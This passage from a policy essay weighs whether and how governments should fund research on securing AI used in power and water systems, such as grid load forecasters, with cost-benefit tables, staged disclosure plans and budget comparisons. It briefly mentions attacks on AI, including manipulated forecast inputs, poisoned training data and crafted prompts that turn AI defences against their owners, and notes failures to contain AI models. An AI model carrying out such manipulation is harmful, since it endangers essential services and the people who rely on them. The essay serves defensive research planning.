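The document doesn't mention power or water systems, but most of these questions apply to them. The fourth question includes how to tell harmless changes in data from planted ones, which a utility must also do when it updates an anomaly detector. DARPA holds that the benefits of continuous learning outweigh its risks, which may be true on a battlefield where conditions change by the hour. A utility usually has time to check its data first and retrain every month, so it may do best to avoid continuous learning.

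DARPA argues that such problems get too little attention because they offer companies little immediate profit. The same argument applies to utilities, but the workshop participants DARPA lists were AI companies and government officials, none of whom have to decide what to do when an evening forecast is wrong.

### The National Academies' missing paper

The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, held a meeting on research priorities for securing AI on 20 and 21 April 2026 at the NSF's request. *Securing AI Systems* (National Academies, 2026) lists seven sessions, which covered, in order, urgency, the definition of AI security, threat modelling, the use of older security methods, agents, evaluation, and priorities. In the same publication, D'Amico (2026) names scientific research, drug discovery and financial services as the high-impact applications under discussion.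 No session was devoted to power, water or OT, although one moderator works on protecting infrastructure at Idaho National Laboratory.

The meeting was meant to inform an issue paper on knowledge gaps and promising research, but the paper does not appear to have been published. The project's web page, the National Academies' *Toward a Research Agenda for Securing Artificial Intelligence*, still listed it as in progress in August 2026, the month the grant described in NSF's *EAGER* ended. Kearney's (2026) late-September overview of the Academies' AI work, *How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety*, did not mention it. The Academies published a different paper in June, described in Galvin's (2026) *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*, but it concerns the effect of AI on cybersecurity in general.

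### Where the agendas agree and what they leave out

A smaller panel reached conclusions similar to the survey's. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), more than 20 experts each chose the ten most important and the ten most cost-effective priorities. Cost-effectiveness combined importance, the effort required and how much others were already doing. Irregular, a security company that co-wrote the agenda with RAND and others, reports in *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) that shared resources, assessment protocols and incident response ranked as the most cost-effective. Many of the most important priorities were also among the hardest to carry out.

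The two exercises therefore support early spending on evaluation and shared tools, including a common format for incident data. They offer much less guidance on which physical systems should come first. Neither the survey's 105 areas nor AI Forge includes research on how well people can run an essential service after both the AI and its sensors have failed.

One programme, the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence For Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems* (AI-FORTS), does focus on infrastructure. Its three parts are defending energy systems against attacks that use AI, using AI to defend them, and protecting the AI that operates, controls or defends those systems, which would include the load forecaster. The programme also aims to help utilities keep operating during a compromise. Its public description does not list research questions or show how the department divides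 its effort among the three parts. A funder could use the six directions to propose specific studies to the programme.

### Publishing results that could help attackers

The three-setting study would produce some results that are safe to publish at once and some that are not. How often the simulation was wrong helps other researchers and tells an attacker very little. A list of the attacks that caused a shortage, with the altered inputs and the evenings on which they worked, would be close to a plan. The team and the utility should agree on how to separate the two before the tests begin, perhaps in four stages:

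1. The utility and its suppliers receive each serious finding as soon as the team confirms it.
2. Other utilities with the same product or feed receive the conditions that cause harm and a suggested safeguard.
3. The public receives the method, the error rates of each setting and the performance of the defences. The team withholds reserve levels and the inputs that worked.
4. After a fixed period, perhaps a year, the team releases the remaining attack data unless an independent reviewer finds that they would still endanger a particular plant.

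An independent laboratory should receive the full data at the second stage so that someone outside the team can check the results. The team can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the complete results at the start, so that anyone can check that the data it releases later is unchanged.

*An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), which has 420 signatories, proposes a similar sequence for a different problem. It asks organisations to tell a new international body when they fail to contain an AI model, and asks that these reports eventually become public. The letter sets no deadline, which is a weakness. CNA reports that AI companies often disclosed such failures weeks or months late in 2026, in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. A research contract should therefore set the release date in advance, and a company or utility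 embarrassed by the results should not be able to postpone it alone.

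## Whether to fund that research in parallel with AI development

Governments can pay for protective research while companies are still building AI models and operators are still installing them, or they can wait until a serious attack shows which studies are worth doing. Waiting costs less at first and avoids research on weaknesses that turn out not to matter. The case for starting now has four premises:

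1. Operators are installing AI before anyone knows how well it withstands attack in a working plant.
2. Infrastructure is slow to change, so a weakness that an operator installs today may stay for years.
3. Defences take years to develop and test.
4. The knowledge benefits operators who did not pay for it, so no single operator has enough reason to buy it.

Infrastructure and research both move slowly, which is a reason to start the work early. Because the work would also benefit operators who did not pay for it, there is a reason for someone other than an individual operator to fund it.

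There is good evidence that deployment has come before the research. For about a quarter of the industrial AI deployments in the SANS survey, respondents didn't know whether the AI could send data or commands to control systems. None of the published attacks on grid models took place in a working grid. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* makes a similar claim about AI in general, but doesn't measure the gap.

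Infrastructure operators can also be slow to make changes. *Operation Patchlight* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, reports that US hospitals take an average of 491 days to apply critical security updates to their equipment. A utility can demand a safeguard if it learns of a weakness before it signs a contract, but afterwards it may have to wait for the next planned shutdown to add one.

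The claim that defences take years to develop is weaker than it used to be. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a funding call from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), notes that experts spent about 27 person-years proving 9,300 lines of the seL4 operating-system kernel correct. AI has since written proofs of this kind for 123 software libraries. But better AI can't speed up research that has to wait for events, such as counting attacks or observing how a forecaster performs over a whole winter.

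Writing about open-source software, IFP argues that an attacker keeps the whole profit from an attack, while the gains from better security are spread over everyone who uses the same code. The benefits of a study of load forecasters would be spread in the same way. Small infrastructure operators are also poor customers for security start-ups, because they are scattered and have little money.

### What a study is worth

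Suppose a weakness in a load forecaster costs each operator that uses it either $10,000 or $400,000 a year on average. Nobody knows which, and the two are equally likely. A safeguard that removes the whole loss costs $100,000 a year.

| What the operator does | Yearly cost if the loss is $10,000 | Yearly cost if the loss is $400,000 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never buys the safeguard | $10,000 | $400,000 | $205,000 |
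| Always buys it | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Learns the true loss, then decides | $10,000 | $100,000 | $55,000 |

Without more information, the operator should buy the safeguard. Knowing the true loss would save it $45,000 a year on average, because half the time it would find that it didn't need the safeguard. An operator that would otherwise buy nothing, as is probably common, would save $150,000.

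If a study costs $5 million and its findings save an operator $45,000 a year, an operator that funded it alone would need 111 years to recover the cost. If 500 similar operators used the findings, they would together save $22.5 million a year and recover the cost in less than three months. An equal share would be only $10,000, but each operator would save more by letting the other 499 pay and reading the results for free.

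This assumes the study gives the right answer. If the study is right only 80% of the time, an operator told its loss is small still faces a 20% chance of losing $400,000. Its expected loss is 0.8 × $10,000 + 0.2 × $400,000 = $88,000, only slightly less than the price of the safeguard. The average saving falls from $45,000 to $6,000 a year, and 500 operators would need 20 months to recover the cost of the study. If the study is right less than about 77% of the time, operators should buy the safeguard whatever it finds, so the study is worth nothing to them.

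The operators also have to be similar for one figure to help all 500. If the loss depends mostly on each utility's climate and reserves, the study would have to produce a test that each utility can run.

### Basic security first

Many people in the industry would spend the money on ordinary operational technology (OT) security. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published in November 2026, draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants from infrastructure, government and the security field. Its 18 recommendations are about baseline cybersecurity, AI-enabled defences for OT, and resilience during disruptions, rather than securing AI models.

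More than 100 companies signed an open letter asking for operators to have wider access to defensive AI. Experts quoted in IANS's *AI Defense Open Letter Highlights Critical Infrastructure Readiness Gap* (2026) responded that operators also need trained staff and stronger security fundamentals to use it.

For an individual utility this is mostly right. A utility whose contractors share a password should fix that before it worries about gradient-based attacks. But cancelling the $5 million study and dividing the money among the 500 operators would give each a single payment of $10,000, which would not pay a security engineer for long. Better passwords at the utility also would not stop someone at the weather company from altering the temperatures.

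The objection is much stronger when both kinds of work share one small budget, as they do at the Energy Department's cybersecurity office. The office has to compare each study with the equipment or training it would displace. Research on running a grid without its AI or its usual sensors should do well in that comparison, because it would also help after an ordinary cyberattack or a storm.

### Waiting for better AI

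A more optimistic objection is that AI will soon produce the defences itself. ARIA argues that attackers have the advantage only because of how people build software today. If developers could prove that a program always behaves as specified, attackers on the network would have no flaws to exploit, and AI is making such proofs practical.

ARIA excludes deception of staff, misconfigured systems and compromised suppliers, so it does not cover a false temperature from a compromised weather company. It cites estimates that the kinds of attack it does cover account for 30% to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks.

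*Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, predicts that AI will transform cyber defence but finds that the best results still come from controlled or pilot settings. It also reports that attackers have poisoned the data of AI-based defences and used crafted prompts to turn those defences against their owners. Operators that buy such defences therefore need to know more about attacks on AI.

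Better AI affects which studies to fund first. If waiting a year for new tools would cut the cost of the $5 million study to $1 million, the funder would save $4 million, but the operators would lose a year of savings. That loss would be $22.5 million with 500 operators, so the funder should start now, but $2.25 million with 50, in which case the funder should wait. The break-even point is about 89 operators.

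AI will probably make it much cheaper to search a model for harmful inputs or to write a safer program, so some of that work can wait. It will help less with a year-long shadow deployment, an incident count or a drill with real control-room staff. A funder with limited money should start those first.

### Findings that help attackers or go out of date

Some findings would help attackers, but a staged release can keep the dangerous details from most readers. There is little to hide about an attack as simple as lowering every temperature, and utilities need the research to find out how many of them would run short.

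Keeping findings current is harder. The Paris Peace Forum's *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026) draws on consultations that the Forum and a French AI safety centre held with researchers and funders in ten countries. Some researchers said their threat scenarios became obsolete while they were still preparing the project. One US philanthropy takes at least five months from a call for proposals to the first payment. In early 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber task a leading model can complete unaided was doubling every 4.7 months, so it could roughly double before the first payment arrives.

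In the example, a study that is right 80% of the time saves 500 operators a total of $3 million a year. The study is worth its $5 million cost if its findings last two years, but not if they last only one.

How long a research finding stays useful depends on what it measures. A success rate for prompt injection against a particular assistant may be useless within months. The forecasting error that a utility's reserves can absorb changes only when the utility adds load, power stations or batteries, and the utility knows when that happens. This is a good reason to measure the consequences of a wrong output before measuring the success rate of today's attacks.

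### Making vendors pay

Companies that sell AI profit from it, so it seems fair that they should pay to make it safe. They already pay for some research. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are the members of the Frontier Model Forum. Its director, Chris Meserole, told a US House subcommittee in June 2026 that it had allocated more than $10 million to AI security research and evaluations since its founding nearly three years earlier. Some of that may be charitable money, because the Paris Peace Forum lists several foundations among the contributors to the Frontier Model Forum's research fund.

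Ten million dollars over three years is very little for six of the world's richest technology companies, although the figure excludes what each spends on its own products. The Forum works on frontier models, and a small company that sells load forecasters to utilities has no comparable fund.

The Federation of American Scientists expects companies to fix failures that customers notice, such as a chatbot that gives bad advice. It expects them to do much less where research has no quick commercial return or where liability is unclear. Liability is unclear, for example, when someone manipulates a forecast.

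The fairest way to divide the funding is by who has the information. A vendor can test its own model and disclose what data it was trained on, and it should pay for both. It can't see how often intruders attack its competitors' customers, and it has little reason to publish a study showing that a $20 weather check works better than its $100,000 product. Public money is better spent on those questions and on the forecasting models that utilities build for themselves, which have no vendor.

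### Slowing deployment instead

Operators could respond to poorly understood risks by installing less AI. This would cost much less than a research programme, but it would not address models already in service. The US NSA, summarising the joint guidance for operators, says to integrate AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks. This is sensible advice, but an operator can't tell whether the benefits outweigh a risk that nobody has measured.

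In the earlier example, the weakness costs either $10,000 or $400,000 a year. If the forecaster saves an operator $60,000 a year compared with its old method, a cautious operator should not install it, because the safeguard costs $100,000 and going without it costs $205,000 on average, both more than the saving. If a study showed that the loss was only $10,000, the operator could install the forecaster without the safeguard and gain $50,000 a year. If the loss were $400,000, the operator would keep its old method. The study is therefore worth an average of $25,000 a year even to an operator that has installed nothing.

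Caution and research work well together, especially for uses that are hard to reverse, such as a model inside a pump controller. The main conflict is over scale, because a $5 million study might never repay its cost if caution kept the number of users to 20 or 30.

### Who pays for what now

Public announcements often combine work that uses AI for defence, such as detecting intruders or repairing code, with work that secures AI itself, such as making a forecasting model harder to manipulate. An AI tool that detects intruders in a utility's network does not make the forecasting model more robust, and it adds another model that somebody has to secure.

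| Programme | Published amount | Main purpose | Work on securing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST and MITRE centres | $20 million for two centres | AI agents for manufacturing, and for detecting and repairing cyberattacks on infrastructure | A stated aim to reduce risks from insecure AI, with no separate amount |
| Genesis Mission | More than $5 billion in federal commitments | AI for science, energy, health and defence | Part of one earlier call; absent from the challenges announced in July 2026 |
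| Energy Department cybersecurity office, technology development | $27 million requested for 2027 | AI-based cyber defence; physical attacks; natural hazards | Part of AI-FORTS and the AI testbeds, with no separate amount |
| AI Forge | None in the June 2026 announcement | AI that is understandable, controllable and robust, for national security | Resistance to deliberate attack is one of three research areas |
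| ARIA's cybersecurity call | £20 million | Security-critical software with AI-assisted proofs | Possible targets include the software that runs AI models |

In December 2025 NIST announced $20 million for MITRE to set up two centres, one for manufacturing and one for infrastructure, but did not say how they would divide the money. By August 2026, NIST was describing the infrastructure centre as a two-year sprint to build AI agents that detect and fix cyber threats at very high speed. That work is nearly all about using AI for cyber defence, so it would be wrong to count the $20 million as spending on weaknesses in the AI systems that infrastructure uses.

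The Genesis Mission is a national programme to speed up science with AI. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists 18 challenges, none of which is about securing AI systems. One is to use AI to plan electricity load and generation and to operate the grid. The programme could therefore increase the number of models that utilities depend on without funding research into how those models fail. An earlier $293 million funding call did include cybersecurity for AI-driven tools among its 26 challenges, according to the Department of Energy.

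The American Institute of Physics reports that the Defense Department was on track to commit more than $200 million to Genesis for the 2026 fiscal year and $1.3 billion for 2027. NASA's figure was an estimate for the next few years. The Department of Energy (2026) separately announced more than $800 million in support from outside partners.

The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) covers 278 projects, the largest of which would receive $60 million for nuclear energy. According to AIP, that is about a fifth of the total, which implies roughly $300 million for all 278. The department warns that selecting a project does not commit it to funding that project.

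The programme most relevant to the load forecaster is also one of the smallest. The Department of Energy's *Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response FY 2027 Congressional Justification* requests $160.2 million for its cybersecurity office, 16% less than the $190 million Congress provided for 2026. The request includes $70 million for protecting energy infrastructure and $27 million for developing technology. Together, that is about 24% less than the $128 million those two activities received in 2026 on a comparable basis.

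The $27 million would pay for ten listed activities. Two clearly concern securing AI: the AI testbeds and the protection of AI used in energy systems. Others address wildfire, extreme weather and attacks on substations. The amount for securing AI is therefore well below $27 million, but the budget does not give the exact figure. MeriTalk describes the request as a shift of research money from traditional cybersecurity to AI, which people who want basic security first would oppose. Congress may not agree to the request. The Federation of American Scientists' *DOE's FY27 Budget Request* reports that appropriators were already tired of the department's reorganisations.

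AI Forge is better focused but has no announced budget. DARPA plans it as a forum, run by a non-profit, in which universities lead the research and AI companies contribute models and computing power. The Federation of American Scientists had proposed almost the same arrangement. A project on grid models would still have to find its own electric utility to work with.

Charities may become important funders of this research. The Paris Peace Forum reports that in July 2026 the Hewlett Foundation pledged $100 million over five years, with protecting critical infrastructure against AI-enabled threats as a core priority. That priority concerns attacks that use AI, so it is unclear whether a study of manipulated AI forecasters would qualify. The European Commission has also announced its first research topic on making models robust against attack.

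### Why a ratio of budgets does not measure the gap

The $20 million for the NIST centres is 0.4% of $5 billion, but that percentage is weak evidence of neglect. Half or more of the $20 million may go to manufacturing, and the $5 billion covers several years and many subjects. The $20 million may also be part of the $5 billion, because NIST counts its two centres as a contribution to Genesis.

The Paris Peace Forum says that for every $400 invested each year in advancing AI, about $1 goes to philanthropically funded research on AI safety and security. In a footnote, it bases the ratio on hundreds of billions of dollars of investment and about $200 million of philanthropy. Those figures don't produce a ratio of 400 to 1, since even $100 billion of investment would make it 500 to 1.

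A corrected ratio would be no more useful. The larger number includes spending on data centres and chips. The smaller one leaves out spending by governments and by the AI companies' own security teams, and it includes a great deal of research unrelated to infrastructure.

Even perfect accounts would not show how much to spend. A $5 million study can guide decisions about equipment worth billions, and doubling the spending on that equipment wouldn't double the cost of the study. A better measure of the gap would be a list of unfunded studies that are worth more than they cost. The first entry might be a $5 million study worth $45,000 a year to each of 500 operators. The Paris Peace Forum reaches a similar view, despite its ratio, concluding that the main problem is how funders allocate money rather than how little there is.

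No agency appears to publish such a list. Until one does, the claim that protective research is underfunded rests on examples of studies that nobody has paid for. These examples are respectable evidence, but they don't give a total.

### Ways to pay, and when to stop

Governments can fund or require this work in several ways. The thresholds below are examples, and a funder should set its own before spending the money.

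| Instrument | Best suited to | Continue if | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | Measurements with an uncertain result, such as a shadow deployment | A utility has granted access within a year, and early findings predict later ones at least 80% of the time | No utility grants access, or accuracy stays below the level that would change a purchase |
| Prizes | A defence with a clear pass mark | An entry holds the forecast error below the limit against an independent attack team | After two rounds, no entry beats a second weather feed |
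| Shared testbeds | Tests that many small operators need | At least 50 organisations use it in a year, and its results match shadow deployments | Users change no purchases or settings as a result |
| Procurement rules | Information and tests that vendors can already provide | Independent retests confirm most of the vendors' results | Vendors supply paperwork that nobody can check, or small utilities receive no bids |
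| Industry levies | Lasting shared work, such as incident records | Operators' documented savings exceed the levy within three years | Savings stay below the levy, or most operators never use the results |

*Grants* are the most flexible option, and they can be quick. The Federation of American Scientists says that more than 10% of projects led to transformative results under an earlier National Science Foundation scheme for fast, small grants. Grants can also be divided into stages, as in the Genesis call, where teams that succeed in a first phase can compete for $6 million to $15 million over three years, according to the Department of Energy. A grid study could use the first stage to secure a utility's cooperation, since failure to get it is the most likely problem.

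Prizes cost little if nobody wins. IFP's *Catalyzing a Golden Age* (2025) recommends them for research on understanding AI models, along with advance market commitments, in which a government promises to buy any product that meets set criteria. Both let researchers choose their own methods. Both are poorly suited to funding incident counts, because a funder cannot set a target number of attacks for researchers to find.

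*Shared testbeds* already exist in Mjölnir and Stormbreaker, so the cheapest next step is to find out whether anyone uses them. Shared testbeds are particularly valuable to small operators. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that differences in resources strongly affect how well operators can manage AI risks.

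*Procurement rules* put the cost on vendors, who pass some of it on to customers. A rule that covered every publicly owned utility would influence vendors more than one small utility following the joint guidance would. But such a rule can only require tests that somebody has already developed, so it can't replace the research.

*Levies* are the most direct way to get money from operators who would rather let others pay. A flat charge of $10,000 on each of 500 operators would raise the $5 million, but it would burden a rural water company far more than a national grid. A charge in proportion to the electricity or water sold would be fairer. Operators would probably want a say in which studies the levy funds, which might improve the choice of questions but would make embarrassing results harder to publish.

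ARIA's call has the strictest schedule of the programmes. Its teams build and verify software for six weeks, an independent team attacks it for one week, and everyone spends the eighth week reviewing the results and choosing the next target. A year-long grid study can't finish anything useful in eight weeks, but it could have an outside attack team and a fixed review every quarter. The reviewers' salaries should not depend on the study continuing.

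Funding this research doesn't always require new money. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that US agencies could move 5% to 10% of their existing AI research funds to security and assurance, though it accepts that the work would then start on a smaller scale. A simpler rule might be enough for the Genesis Mission. Any project that builds a model for operating the grid would have to reserve part of its budget for an independent team to attack the model before a utility relies on it.
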